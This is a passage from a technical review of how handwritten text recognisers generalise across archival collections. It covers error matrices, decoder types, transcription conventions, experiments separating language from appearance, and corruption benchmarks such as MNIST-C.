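A row's diagonal cell is worth checking before the rest of the row. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza mark seven cases in which the model did not converge, that is, training never produced a working recogniser. Five are on the Washington papers, which have only 325 training lines, and two are on Saint-Gall, which has about 1,400. The simpler CRNN converged on both collections, reaching 8.2% on Washington.

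Comparisons between training sets can mislead when a model has failed to learn from one of them. The LT recogniser has an error rate of 79.6% on the Washington papers after training on them and 32.3% after training on IAM. The higher figure shows only that 325 lines were too few to train this model.

The published in-distribution averages leave out the failed cases. They also match the individual results only if two further scores of about 17% are left out, for C-SAN on READ 2016 and HTR-VT on Saint-Gall. Including those scores would raise C-SAN's average from 9.7% to 10.8% and HTR-VT's from 7.5% to 9.1%. The out-of-distribution averages cover all seven targets. For these two recognisers, the true gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution results is therefore slightly smaller than the published one, but still large.

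### CTC against autoregressive decoding

An autoregressive decoder learns more of its training language than a CTC model does, so we would expect its error rate to rise more on a new collection. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza found a difference in that direction. With the best training collection for each target, the four CTC recognisers had an average error rate of 40.4% and the four autoregressive ones 48.7%, about a fifth higher. The researchers describe the differences as not substantial but still recommend CTC.

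The result does not depend on picking the best source. In the all-pairs column, every CTC recogniser has a lower error than every autoregressive one. The result also holds without the two small sources on which several models failed. Over the remaining five sources, the mean error is 58.4% for CTC and 67.2% for autoregressive decoding.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza rebuilt all four autoregressive recognisers from the published descriptions because no code had been released. Of the four CTC recognisers, they had to rebuild only C-SAN, which generalises worst. Some of the gap might therefore come from imperfect copies or from settings that the original designers would have tuned better.

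The other reason is that the advantage disappears when word errors are counted. Averaged in the same way from the paper's supplement, the out-of-distribution WER is 84.7% for the CTC recognisers and 85.0% for the autoregressive ones. This is possibly because the two designs spread their mistakes differently. A CTC model that misreads one letter in each of five words gets all five wrong with five edits. An autoregressive decoder may get four of the words right and replace the fifth with a different word, which takes as many edits but makes only one word wrong. The study did not test this explanation, and with about five words in six wrong, there is little room for a difference between designs to show. These results give an archive that wants searchable words no reason to prefer either design.

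### Model size and the choice of checkpoint

Larger recognisers did not generalise better. The largest, Kang, has 90 million parameters and the second-highest best-source error, while VAN has 2.7 million parameters and the lowest error. Size is confounded with decoder type, but the four CTC recognisers alone show no trend either. All of these models were trained from scratch on at most 20,000 lines, so the result is not evidence about very large models pretrained on other material.

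A model might also read other collections well at some stage of training, then lose that ability as it fits its source more closely. Researchers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training and usually keep the one with the lowest error on validation lines from the source. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza compared this rule with two others. One chose the checkpoint with the lowest average error on validation data from all the datasets except the target. The other, which they call an oracle, deliberately broke the zero-shot condition by using validation data from the target.

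The three stopping rules gave practically identical results. Even using transcribed lines from the target collection to choose the model did not produce a much better one. The error therefore does not come from stopping training at the wrong moment, and testers need not worry much about which rule a study used.

VAN's 1.1-point lead over the CRNN in the best-source column is weak evidence for preferring it. The study gives one figure per cell with no measure of variation between runs, and the CRNN is slightly ahead in the all-pairs column.

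### Training on several collections

Real archives draw on more than one source. A leave-one-dataset-out test comes closer to practice by training the model on all the datasets except one and scoring it on the one left out. However, it yields only one result per dataset and no longer shows which source helped.

In *Align, Minimize and Diversify*, Alfaro-Contreras and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024) compared training on one collection with training on two, using single words from IAM, the Washington papers, and Esposalles, a set of old marriage records in Catalan. On Washington, the error was 55.5% for a model trained on IAM, 78.7% for one trained on Esposalles, and 51.7% for one trained on both. On Esposalles, the error was 52.9% with IAM, 109.7% with Washington, and 48.1% with both. Adding the weaker source to IAM lowered the error slightly each time, even though that source gave very poor results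 alone.

On the third target, IAM, training on Washington and Esposalles separately gave error rates of 98.1% and 79.9%, but training on both together gave 33.6%. It is hard to see why combining two single-writer collections would help so much when training on either one alone was almost no use for reading IAM. Someone should repeat that run before anyone relies on the result.

In *Domain Adaptation Based Pipeline for Character Classification and Handwritten Text Recognition*, Imbert, Corbillé and colleagues (2026) trained a CRNN on 11,903 lines from 17 documents in German, English, Swedish and Danish, then tested it on five unseen documents. The CER ranged from 9.89% to 35.63%, with a mean of 23.3% over three runs. Four of the five test documents are German, and no single-source model in either matrix came close to these error rates on German. However, the test documents differ from those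 in READ 2016, and the training set already contained German, so the number of sources does not fully explain the lower error rates.

Training further on a single transcribed page sometimes removed much of the remaining error. It cut the error on a document named Schwerin from 28.74% to 10.25%, but on the Italian document, Ricordi, only from 25.35% to 22.64%.

### Alphabets

A matrix needs a common set of output characters, and how a study builds that set affects the scores. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza's accent-free set has 94 symbols, four of which are technical markers. Rodrigo alone has 115 characters, so the set must merge at least 25 of these with others or omit them.

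Merging lowers the error, especially when a model is tested on a collection it wasn't trained on. A model trained on French letters can learn the accents, so it loses little by having to produce them. A model trained on English has seen hardly any, so without merging it would get nearly every accented letter in a French target wrong. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) shows how much accents can matter. It reports zero-shot errors of 15.73% to 32.58% for six general text-reading systems on archival pages in Lakota, a Native American language. Most of the errors were missing accents and similar marks on letters that the systems had otherwise read correctly, and stripping the accents before scoring would have hidden more than half of the errors.

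Pathirage and colleagues instead took the union of the seven alphabets, after standardising the labels and dropping rare characters. Every model then has an output for every character, but never learns when to use a character that its training collection lacks. This raises the error on other collections, and can raise it more in one direction than the other. Alfaro-Contreras and Calvo-Zaragoza calculated that IAM's alphabet covers 97% of the Esposalles alphabet, which covers only 74% of IAM's. The missing characters are probably uncommon, so they can explain only a few points of an error near 80%.

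Dropping rare characters lowers the error slightly everywhere. Pathirage and colleagues used a cut-off of 25 occurrences, so even twenty dropped characters would occur at most 500 times in a collection of 10,000 lines, or once every twenty lines on average.

Some studies score only part of the text. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) criticises researchers who count only unaccented letters and digits, because this hides errors in punctuation and special characters. It also reports its own normalised CER, which ignores punctuation and capitalisation. Readers comparing two studies should check that both scored the same characters.

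### Transcription rules

Two editors can correctly transcribe the same handwriting in different ways. If a clerk wrote "wch" for "which", one project may copy the abbreviation and another expand it. A model trained on the second project's texts and tested on the first's reads the word correctly and outputs "which", but this counts as two errors against a true text of three characters, a CER of 67%. In the opposite direction, the output "wch" has two errors against a true text of five characters, a CER of 40%. A mismatch in transcription rules raises the off-diagonal error without affecting the diagonal, and can make the matrix asymmetric even when the handwriting does not differ.

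Error rates on the diagonal, where a model is trained and tested on the same collection, hardly change because the model can learn whichever transcription rule that collection follows. *Nuremberg Letterbooks* (2024) provides several transcriptions of the same fifteenth-century German manuscripts. A recogniser had similar error rates whether it had to copy the abbreviations or expand them. The rates were slightly lower with expansion because the errors were divided by the length of a longer text.

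Inconsistent transcription rules cause problems. *The Challenges of HTR Model Training* (2022) describes a French project in which the first version of one model gave disappointing results, especially on abbreviations. The project then had to apply its new guidelines to pages it had already transcribed.

Rules about spaces affect WER far more than CER. *Handling Heavily Abbreviated Manuscripts* (2021) compared several ways to produce a normalised text of one manuscript leaf. A recogniser that produced the text on its own scored 7.46% CER and 54.68% WER. When a second program divided the text into words, the scores were 6.89% and 34.01%. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) points out that ambiguous capitals and punctuation can also inflate error rates.

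Careful annotators following the same guidelines also disagree. For *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, two annotators transcribed the same 127 lines and differed by 2.6% CER, with a range of 1.6% to 4.5% between manuscripts. These figures don't carry over directly to European archives, but they indicate the scale of disagreement. It is as large as the error in a typical diagonal cell, where the training and test collections are the same, but far smaller than the off-diagonal mean of 54.4%. Differences in transcription rules could explain a large part of the cross-dataset error only in heavily abbreviated texts.

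Plain mistakes in the reference texts usually raise the error rate. *Performance Gap Analysis between Latin and Arabic Scripts HTR* (2026) attributes the high error rates on three Arabic-script datasets largely to faulty labels, including lines with the wrong text or the wrong orientation. As far as Pathirage and colleagues know, a recognition model produced the reference texts for the Swedish volumes in the newer matrix, and nobody has corrected them in detail. A recogniser trained on such texts may learn to repeat the earlier model's regular mistakes, which are then scored as correct, and this lowers the error rates on the diagonal. When a recogniser trained on another collection reads those words correctly, its readings are counted as errors.

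### Lines cut in advance

Both matrices use lines marked in the datasets' own annotations, which lowers the error rate in every cell by excluding mistakes in finding the lines on a page. Pathirage and colleagues measured this effect in their study of line segmentation. With the annotated line positions, recognisers trained on nine historical collections had CERs between 1.61% and 5.02%. The researchers then replaced those positions with the output of automatic line detectors trained on other collections.

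The best detector, Hi-SAM, added 2.9 to 5.3 percentage points to the error on average, depending on its training data. YOLO, another widely used detector, added 4.4 to 20 points. Some individual results were much worse than the average. With Hi-SAM trained on a volume of the Nuremberg letterbooks, the error on GBG 2 rose from 2.96% to 23.58%. In all of these tests the recogniser had trained on the target collection and only the detector was new to it. For an archive with no transcriptions, the recogniser would be new to the collection too, and badly cut lines may then add more or less error than they did in these tests.

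## Experiments on the cause of cross-dataset error: language or appearance

When a recogniser trained on IAM is tested on READ 2016, both the language and the appearance of the writing change, so an error matrix can't show how much of the error comes from each. The text is German instead of English, so it contains unfamiliar letter sequences. The letter shapes, ink, paper and scan also differ.

If language causes most of the errors, typed texts from the right place and period could help an archive that has no transcriptions, even without images. If appearance causes most of them, the archive could use its own untranscribed scans.

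### Measuring the distance between collections

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza looked for the cause of the errors in their 336 cross-dataset results by measuring how much each pair of collections differs in text and, separately, in images.

Their measure of textual divergence compares n-grams, which are sequences of n characters. For each n from 1 to 5, let Pₙ(g) be the share of the source's n-grams that are g, and Qₙ(g) the share of the target's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

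Dₙ = the sum, over all n-grams g, of Pₙ(g) · log(Pₙ(g) / Qₙ(g))

and the textual divergence is the average over the five lengths:

textual divergence = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅) / 5

If a letter pair makes up 2% of the pairs in the source and 0.5% in the target, it adds 0.02 × ln 4, or about 0.028, to D₂. Two collections with identical frequencies have a divergence of zero. The formula weights each n-gram by its frequency in the source, so a sequence that occurs only in the target adds nothing directly, even though the recogniser was not trained on it.

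*How to Choose Pretrained Handwriting Recognition Models for Single Writer Fine-Tuning* (Pippi, 2023) had already ranked training collections by this kind of divergence. Models pretrained on collections whose text was closer to the target's generally had lower error after fine-tuning on 1.25% of the target data. However, the best collection for the papers of the Italian poet Leopardi matched them in both language and period, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of language.

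For visual divergence, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. They trained one autoencoder per collection, on line images of 64 by 1,024 pixels compressed to 512 numbers. They then ran it on lines from another collection and measured the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

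visual divergence = the average, over target lines x, of ‖A(x) − x‖²

Here A(x) is the image rebuilt by the source's autoencoder. An autoencoder should rebuild images well if they resemble its training images, so a large difference indicates that the target looks unlike the source.

### The factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that account for the correlations among many measured ones. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza applied it to the two divergences and each recogniser's size, plus its error and calibration (how closely its confidence matches its accuracy) on both the source and the target. They kept four factors. A measured variable's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

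Textual divergence dominates the first factor, with a loading of 0.92 when computed from the target's own transcriptions and 0.84 when computed from generic text in the target's language. Out-of-distribution error has a loading of 0.62 on this factor. On the second factor, visual divergence has a loading of 0.92 and out-of-distribution error has a loading of −0.3. The other two factors mainly reflect calibration and model size. The researchers conclude that textual divergence explains most of the out-of-distribution error and that visual divergence has a modest effect.

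The first part of that conclusion is too strong. If the factors are uncorrelated, as the paper describes them, the square of a factor's loading is the share of variation it accounts for. The textual factor then accounts for 0.62², or about 38%, of the variation in out-of-distribution error, and the visual factor accounts for 9%, leaving more than half unexplained by either.

The visual loading of −0.3 also contradicts the researchers' claim that performance falls somewhat as visual divergence rises. It means that error tends to be lower for pairs with higher visual divergence.

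The measure of visual similarity may be flawed. The researchers give READ 2016 and Bentham as an example of a similar pair, and RIMES and Rodrigo as an example of a very different one. Yet the CRNN trained on Bentham has an error of 78.7% on READ 2016, while the one trained on RIMES has an error of only 47.1% on Rodrigo. The researchers point out that their similar pairs have similar stroke densities. An autoencoder's error may depend largely on how much ink a line contains and how it is spread, and little on whether the letters are familiar. In the German cursive of READ 2016's period, for example, an "e" looks much like a modern "n". If the measure misses such differences, it can't show that appearance has little effect on recognition error.

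The 336 data points also provide less evidence than 336 independent ones would. The divergence between two collections does not depend on the recogniser, so all eight recognisers share the same 42 pairs. Those pairs come from only seven collections, each of which appears in 12 pairs, so one unusual collection, such as READ 2016, can affect the correlations a great deal.

The study has only one collection each for French, German, Latin and Spanish. Every test of an English-trained model on Spanish, for example, uses the same manuscript from 1545. The apparent effect of textual divergence may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar letter shapes, and no statistical method can separate the two in these data.

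### Changing the language of the training text

An experiment with synthetic lines in the same study gives better evidence about language. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza took English, French, Spanish, German and Latin text from WIT, a multilingual dataset of images and captions. They rendered it as 100,000 lines, split equally among the languages, in 4,000 handwriting-style fonts. They trained each of the eight recognisers separately on each language and tested every resulting model on the seven real collections. The fonts were the same for every language, so if two versions of the same recogniser perform differently on a test collection, the difference comes from the language of the training text.

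The table gives the average CER of the eight recognisers, in per cent, calculated from the full results in the paper's supplement. The last column averages the four languages that do not match the target.

| Target | Language | Trained on matching language | Trained on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | English | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| RIMES | French | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| Washington | English | 28.5 | 36.6 |
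| Bentham | English | 32.3 | 42.3 |
| Saint-Gall | Latin | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| Rodrigo | Spanish | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| READ 2016 | German | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Average | | 34.4 | 40.6 |

Training on the wrong language raises the error rate by about 6 percentage points on average, but recognisers trained on the right language still misread about a third of the characters. On READ 2016, which is in German, training on German text hardly helps. The error rate is still 79%, so the main obstacle there must be something other than language.

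The increase in error from the wrong language also depends on the decoder. It averages 4.9 points for the four CTC recognisers and 7.6 for the four autoregressive ones. This fits the argument that an autoregressive decoder learns more of its training language.

These figures may understate the effect of language. The WIT text is modern, so German captions match the language of the Bozen records only loosely. Individual results are also noisy. The largest recogniser read five of the seven collections, including all three English ones, better after training on Latin than after training on the matching language. Training on Latin is unlikely to prepare a recogniser for English better than training on English does, so one of those training runs probably went unusually well or badly. The researchers also chose the models by their error on transcribed validation lines from the target collection,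 so these are not strictly zero-shot results.

Training on large amounts of synthetic text in the target language does not reduce error to the level reached by training on real collections. In *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies*, Garrido-Munoz, Panariello and colleagues (2026) generated 25 million samples each in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. They trained six recognisers on this synthetic text and tested them on real collections in the same language. Average error ranged from 35.2% to 41.7% across the recognisers, compared with 4.2% to 5.4% for models trained on the real collections.

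They then tested whether the adjustment from fonts to real handwriting carries over between languages. They trained a synthetic Italian model further on real Italian handwriting, for example, and recorded how much each parameter changed. Adding a scaled copy of those changes to the synthetic Spanish model produced a Spanish model that had seen no real Spanish handwriting:

new Spanish model = synthetic Spanish model + α · (real Italian model − synthetic Italian model)

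The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Combining corrections from several languages, with more weight for languages whose n-grams resemble the target's, lowered the average error by roughly 4 to 8 points. In some cases, the similarity weights made little difference. The CRNN's error was 34.7% with the best similarity weights and 34.8% with equal weights.

Garrido-Munoz and colleagues conclude that part of the correction is specific to a language and part helps in any language. The part that helps in any language is good evidence for a cause other than language. The language-specific part is less certain because the study has only one real collection per language. A correction worked best when its language matched the target's, but that correction came from the target collection itself and could also have carried over the look of its handwriting.

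### Changing the words within one collection

Meyer and colleagues held appearance constant in a different way. They divided the word images of a single collection into a source part and a target part, so paper, ink and scanning were the same in both. In one split, the two parts shared no words. In the other, an algorithm sorted the words into two groups by the letter pairs they contain, which made the target's letter sequences differ even more from the source's.

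With the sharper split, the small autoregressive recogniser's error rose from 7.6% on the source words to 23.4% on the target words in IAM, and from 4.3% to 29.9% in RIMES. With the split that separates only the vocabulary, it rose to 15.8% in IAM and 18.1% in RIMES. Three other autoregressive models also had much higher errors on the target words. Unfamiliar letter sequences alone can therefore cause large errors, at least for this kind of decoder.

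The researchers then added a replaceable 5-gram language model to the recogniser. At each step, the decoder receives the probabilities that this model assigns to the next character. Training uses a 5-gram model built from the source text. At test time, the user replaces it with one built from target text, which doesn't require any target images.

On the sharper splits, the replacement lowered the target error from 18.0% to 10.1% on IAM and from 25.4% to 19.2% on RIMES. The starting figures are lower than before because this version of the recogniser was also trained with errors in the earlier characters. Using the 5-gram model a second time, to choose among the finished candidates, lowered the errors to 8.4% and 10.7%. The IAM figure is close to the 6.9% error on the source words. Since only the language model changed, most of the extra error on IAM must have come from the decoder's learned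 predictions about text.

These splits are harsher than many real changes of text, because the algorithm chose the target words for their unfamiliar letter pairs. The same study included a more natural test on French complaint forms. A recogniser trained on one name field and tested on the surname field had an error of 6.3%, up from 2.5% but still far below the errors in the cross-dataset matrices.

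### Changing the look of the training images

Earlier work suggested that adapting a model to the appearance of the target handwriting could remove many errors. *Unsupervised Writer Adaptation for Synthetic to Real Handwritten Word Recognition* (Kang, 2020) gives examples of handwritten words that a model trained on fonts misread as gibberish. Most of the mistakes were confusions between letters that look alike, and adapting the model with unlabelled target images corrected the examples shown.

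In 2024, Alfaro-Contreras and Calvo-Zaragoza adapted a CTC recogniser using only target images. The method adjusts the early, visual layers so that the average and spread of their outputs on target images match those recorded on the source. It also rewards confident predictions and penalises giving the same output for every image. The later layers, which combine information along the word, stay fixed, so any language patterns stored there remain those of the source.

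For a recogniser trained on IAM, adaptation lowered the error on the Washington papers from 55.5% to 20.6%, and on the Catalan records of Esposalles from 52.9% to 30.7%. It did little for models that started with very high error, such as the one trained on Washington, which went from 98.1% to 95.5% on IAM. The researchers used transcribed target lines to decide when to stop adapting, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so an archive without transcriptions might not achieve the same gains. They name the lack of language adaptation as the method's main limitation.

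The largest test of appearance is by Pathirage and colleagues, who applied DRA-HTR to all 42 pairs in their matrix. The method redraws source lines in the visual style of the target and trains on the redrawn lines. It has three stages:

1. They train the CRNN on source lines and their transcriptions.
2. They train an image generator on source lines and untranscribed target lines. One part of it extracts a map of the writing from the source line, and another summarises the target's style in a short list of numbers. The generator builds a new image from the two. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell patches of generated images from patches of real target images, which pushes the generator towards the target's look. Later in training, the generator is also penalised if the recogniser can no longer read the source text in the new image.
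3. They train the recogniser on the redrawn lines, paired with the original source transcriptions.

A model adapted from IAM to READ 2016 learns from English sentences drawn to look like the Bozen records. Its error on READ 2016 falls from 77.48% to 16.59%, even though it receives no German text.

Across the 42 pairs, redrawing lowers the mean error from 54.4% to 15.4%. The recogniser averages 3.0% on its own collections, so redrawing removes about three-quarters of the gap. An earlier version of the method reached only 28.9%, and its results varied far more between runs.

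In the same matrix, the six same-language pairs had an average error 25.6 points below that of the other 36 before adaptation, and 4.9 points below it afterward (11.2% against 16.1%). On the Norwegian book 72702, a model adapted from the English IAM had an error of 5.09%, close to the 4.27% for one adapted from the other Norwegian book. On GBG 2, a volume of Swedish police records, a Norwegian source gave a slightly lower error than the other Swedish volume. Much of the original advantage of a shared language therefore seems to have come from similar-looking handwriting or pages.

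### Doubts about the redrawing experiment

It is unclear which aspects of appearance the method changes. Pathirage and colleagues write that the redrawn lines take on the target's background, contrast, ink and stroke thickness, while the letters keep their source shapes. If so, a model trained on modern English letter shapes learnt to read more than 80% of the characters in old German handwriting, which is surprising given how different some of the letters are. The researchers based their description of the redrawn lines on a visual check of example images, which could miss changes to the letter shapes. Comparing individual letters before and after redrawing would help settle this.

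The experiment also doesn't control for the extra variety that redrawing adds to the training lines, which might help whatever the style. A useful control would be to redraw IAM in the style of a third collection, such as Bentham, train the recogniser on those lines, and test it on READ 2016. If the error still fell sharply, the gain would not depend on matching the look of the target.

The team kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on "the validation set" but does not specify whether those lines came from the source or the target. In Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza's experiments without adaptation, this choice barely affected the results. It could matter more here because the training of such generators is often unstable, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 39 points.

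### Correction by a language model

Pathirage and colleagues then added a correction step that uses knowledge of the target language. They gave Qwen, a large language model, the recogniser's 20 best candidates for each line and the recognised text of the neighbouring lines. They instructed it to choose or combine candidates, make as few further changes as possible and preserve historical spelling. The mean error fell from 15.39% to 13.23%.

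Correction reduced error by an average of 4.2 points on the two English targets and 1.4 points on the other five. Qwen may be better at English, and its training data may have included published texts such as Bentham's.

Some of the 2.16-point gain comes from correcting visual errors, since a language model can repair a letter that the recogniser misread because of a stain. For example, correction lowered the error of a recogniser trained on Bentham and tested on IAM from 9.94% to 6.61%, although its training text was in English. Correction can also fail when the language is the problem, because none of the candidates may be close enough to the true text. The 2.16 points are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the error due to language.

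A much simpler language model did almost as well as Qwen in the one case where the researchers compared several methods, the recogniser adapted from READ 2016 to Bentham. Qwen lowered the error from 13.53% to 9.31%, while a 5-gram model trained on English books lowered it to 10.62% and took about a tenth of the time per line.

### Reliance on local image statistics

Recognisers may make so many errors when the ink or paper changes because they depend heavily on small-scale properties of the image. Nuriel, Fogel and Litman (2021), in *TextAdaIN*, tested this on single words by altering the recogniser's internal features during training.

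At each layer, a recogniser holds a grid of numbers for every visual feature. The average and spread of these numbers describe properties such as contrast and texture. The researchers sometimes replaced the average and spread of one image with those of another. One version did this for the whole image. The other, TextAdaIN, divided the image into five windows along its width, each about as wide as one letter in an average English word, and replaced the values window by window.

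Exchanging whole-image values with a probability of 25% at each layer hardly affected accuracy on IAM, which was 85.8% with the exchanges and 85.7% without them. Exchanging values between windows at the same rate lowered accuracy to 74.7%. Recognisers thus seem to depend far more on local image statistics than on the overall look of the image.

An ideal recogniser might also have lost accuracy, because it too needs local detail to tell letters apart, and exchanging values between windows sometimes erased parts of letters. A better sign of overreliance on local detail is that exchanging values with a probability of only 1% raised accuracy, to 87.3% on ordinary images and from 62.0% to 72.0% on images with added noise.

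Nuriel and colleagues did not test recognisers across collections, and the ones they used are now several years old, but their results suggest how DRA-HTR could help without changing letter shapes. Stroke thickness, ink texture and contrast are local properties, and redrawing brings them closer to the target's. A recogniser that had learned to identify an "a" by the texture of one kind of pen would benefit from examples of the same "a" in another pen's texture.

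### How far the results conflict

The factor analysis ranks language first, but redrawing the images without changing the text removed most of the cross-dataset gap. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the factor analysis shows which factors vary with error across pairs of datasets, while the redrawing experiment shows how much error falls when only the appearance changes.

A factor analysis can't detect a cause that affects every pair equally. If unfamiliar appearance added 40 points to the error of every pair, and unfamiliar language added from 0 to 15, language would explain all the variation between pairs even though appearance caused most of the error.

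The choice of decoder may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Pathirage and colleagues used only a CTC recogniser, which depends less on its training language, while Meyer and colleagues tested only autoregressive ones. The languages also differ. English, German, Norwegian and Swedish are all Germanic, but the factor analysis also covers French, Spanish and Latin. Redrawing might remove less of the error between English and Latin.

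DRA-HTR also uses images from the target dataset, which the zero-shot tests exclude. Its 15.4% is therefore not comparable with zero-shot scores, though comparing it with the same recogniser before adaptation is still valid.

The two causes probably also interact. A recogniser can read clear letters with little use of context, but when the letters are unfamiliar it may rely more on the patterns of its training language, so a mismatch in language causes more errors. Making the images familiar could then remove some errors that better language knowledge would also have removed, and the error could not be divided cleanly between the two causes.

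For CTC recognisers on these collections, the evidence favours appearance as the larger cause of error. The error on READ 2016 stays near 79% with the right language and the wrong appearance, but falls below 17% with the wrong language and approximately the right appearance. This is less certain for autoregressive recognisers, because nobody has run a comparable redrawing experiment on them.

### A crossed experiment

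A direct test would vary the language and appearance of the training text independently. This requires four training sets, one for each combination of English or German text with the appearance of IAM or READ 2016. Every model would be tested on the same READ 2016 test lines. Pathirage and colleagues have already measured three of the four combinations, at least approximately. The table gives the CER on READ 2016 in per cent.

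| Training text | IAM's look | READ 2016's look |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77.48 | 16.59 (redrawn) |
| German | not measured | 3.55 |

Let E(text, look) be the error in each cell. The effect of language can then be measured twice:

with IAM's look: E(English, IAM) − E(German, IAM)

with READ 2016's look: E(English, READ) − E(German, READ)

If the two differences are equal, the effects of language and appearance simply add together; otherwise, the effect of one depends on the other. In the existing figures, the second difference is about 13 points. This is probably too high, because the German lines are real and the English ones are redrawn, so the difference includes any errors caused by flaws in the redrawing.

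To avoid that problem, the same generator should produce all four training sets, even where real lines exist. It would redraw IAM's text in IAM's style as well as in READ 2016's. The German text should come from READ 2016's training pages, so that it matches the test lines in period and subject matter without containing them. All four sets should have the same number of lines and use the same alphabet.

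A further version of the experiment could separate the effect of letter shapes from that of the page's appearance. People who can write the old German script could copy the English and German texts with a modern pen on clean paper, once in that script and once in their ordinary handwriting. The writers, pens and scanner would stay the same, so a difference in error between the two scripts would come from the letter shapes. The generator could then add the look of READ 2016's ink and paper to each version.

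Each combination needs several training runs, with both a CTC and an autoregressive recogniser. The experiment should cover several pairs of collections, including some that share a language but look very different. Bentham and IAM would make a good first addition, because both are in English and the unadapted CRNN is far more accurate on one than the other.

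## Corruption tests: measuring error on deliberately damaged images

A corruption test changes only the image, so the tester does not have to separate the effects of language from those of appearance. A program adds noise, blur or some other fixed kind of damage to ordinary test images, and the tester compares the error before and after. The test also needs no new transcriptions.

### Choosing the damage

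The usual format comes from ImageNet-C, a test for classifiers of photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, adapted the idea to handwritten digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, using four criteria:

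- Non-triviality: the damage must make models misread more digits.
- Preserved meaning: a person must still read the same digit.
- Realism: a camera, the surroundings or a mark on the paper could plausibly cause the damage.
- Breadth: the corruptions must cover many kinds of failure, without several that test the same weakness.

To judge breadth, Mu and Gilmer trained networks on various combinations of the 31 corruptions and avoided groups on which performance was very similar. The final set includes noise and blur, changes of position, size and angle, extra marks such as spatter and zigzag lines, and an edge detector that replaces each digit with its outline. Each corruption has a single severity, which they tuned until it worsened the models' performance but left the digits legible.

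These criteria conflict. Scanners add noise, but a scanner is unlikely to turn a digit into its outline. A tester who keeps only the kinds of damage that hurt models also can't use the average error to estimate error in ordinary use, because it leaves out the harmless kinds.

### Results on digits

Mu and Gilmer's ordinary convolutional network correctly classified 99.22% of undamaged MNIST digits and an average of 91.21% across the benchmark. That average includes the undamaged digits as a sixteenth condition. On the 15 corruptions alone, the average was 90.68%, so the network's error rate was about 12 times as high as on undamaged digits.

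The table gives accuracy in per cent for the corruptions with the most striking results. The last column gives the ordinary network's accuracy after further training on all the corruptions except the one in that row.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Trained on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22 | 98.45 | 99.06 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 60.36 | 87.39 |
| Outline only | 67.17 | 80.54 | 73.98 |
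| Stripe | 91.47 | 80.20 | 75.36 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 50.08 | 96.57 |
| Scaling | 96.01 | 91.91 | 85.40 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 10.36 | 94.99 |

Two of the 15 corruptions, translation and outline, together cause more than half of the ordinary network's errors on the corrupted images. Translation only moves the digit within the frame, but every MNIST digit sits near the centre, so the network had little chance to learn that position doesn't matter.

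Training on some kinds of damage did little, on average, to improve accuracy on others. When Mu and Gilmer held out each of the 31 corruptions in turn, average accuracy on the held-out one rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Results varied widely, with accuracy rising by 31 points on translation but falling by 16 on the stripe and by 11 on scaling. Average accuracy on the 14 corruptions in the benchmark other than translation fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%.

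Training on all 31 corruptions, including the one tested, raised the average to 98.0%. Mu and Gilmer therefore warn that a model trained on the test corruptions will look far more robust than it is.

### Adversarial training and noise training

Mu and Gilmer also tested three adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained on images altered to mislead them. These networks averaged 78.86%, 80.06% and 81.14% accuracy on the benchmark, at least ten points below the ordinary network. The table above shows the one with the lowest average, whose accuracy fell to 10.36% on brightened images, about the same as random guessing.

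Earlier work on one network of this kind suggests why. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. The network had learned to round each pixel to black or white at about half brightness, which removes any small change an attacker makes. Brightening the whole image can push the background past the halfway point, and the rounding then erases the digit.

These comparisons are imperfect because some of the adversarially trained networks also had different architectures. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same architecture. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on MNIST-C in all three of their comparisons, from 86.9% to 75.6%, from 74.3% to 68.6% and from 89.8% to 87.0%.

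It raised accuracy under some kinds of damage in the first of these comparisons, from 72% to 84% on outlines and from 50% to 63% on fog. The overall effect also varies by dataset. Rusak and colleagues found that one widely used network's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 39.2% to 29.1%, but other researchers have reported gains on sets of smaller photographs.

Adding random noise to half of the training images worked better. It raised average accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4%, and accuracy under one adversarial attack from 55.8% to 73.6%. The gain on MNIST-C may be slightly overstated, because Rusak and colleagues used the noise strength that gave the best result on MNIST-C itself.

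This seems to conflict with Mu and Gilmer's finding that training on 30 corruptions hardly improves accuracy on another. Much of the difference comes from the starting networks. About half of the gain from noise training came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. Mu and Gilmer's network already scored 91.68% on fog, so it had little room to improve. The two ordinary networks differed this much on fog even though their accuracy on undamaged digits was nearly the same, at 99.1% and 99.22%.

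### Nine networks on Tamil letters

Newer networks show the same kind of gap. In October 2026, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash published *uTHCD-C*, a corruption test for handwritten Tamil. The underlying dataset has 90,950 images of 156 characters by 753 writers. The test applies ten corruptions, each at five severities. One of them, stroke thinning, is specific to writing. It reduces each character to a skeleton one pixel wide and then thickens it to a set width.

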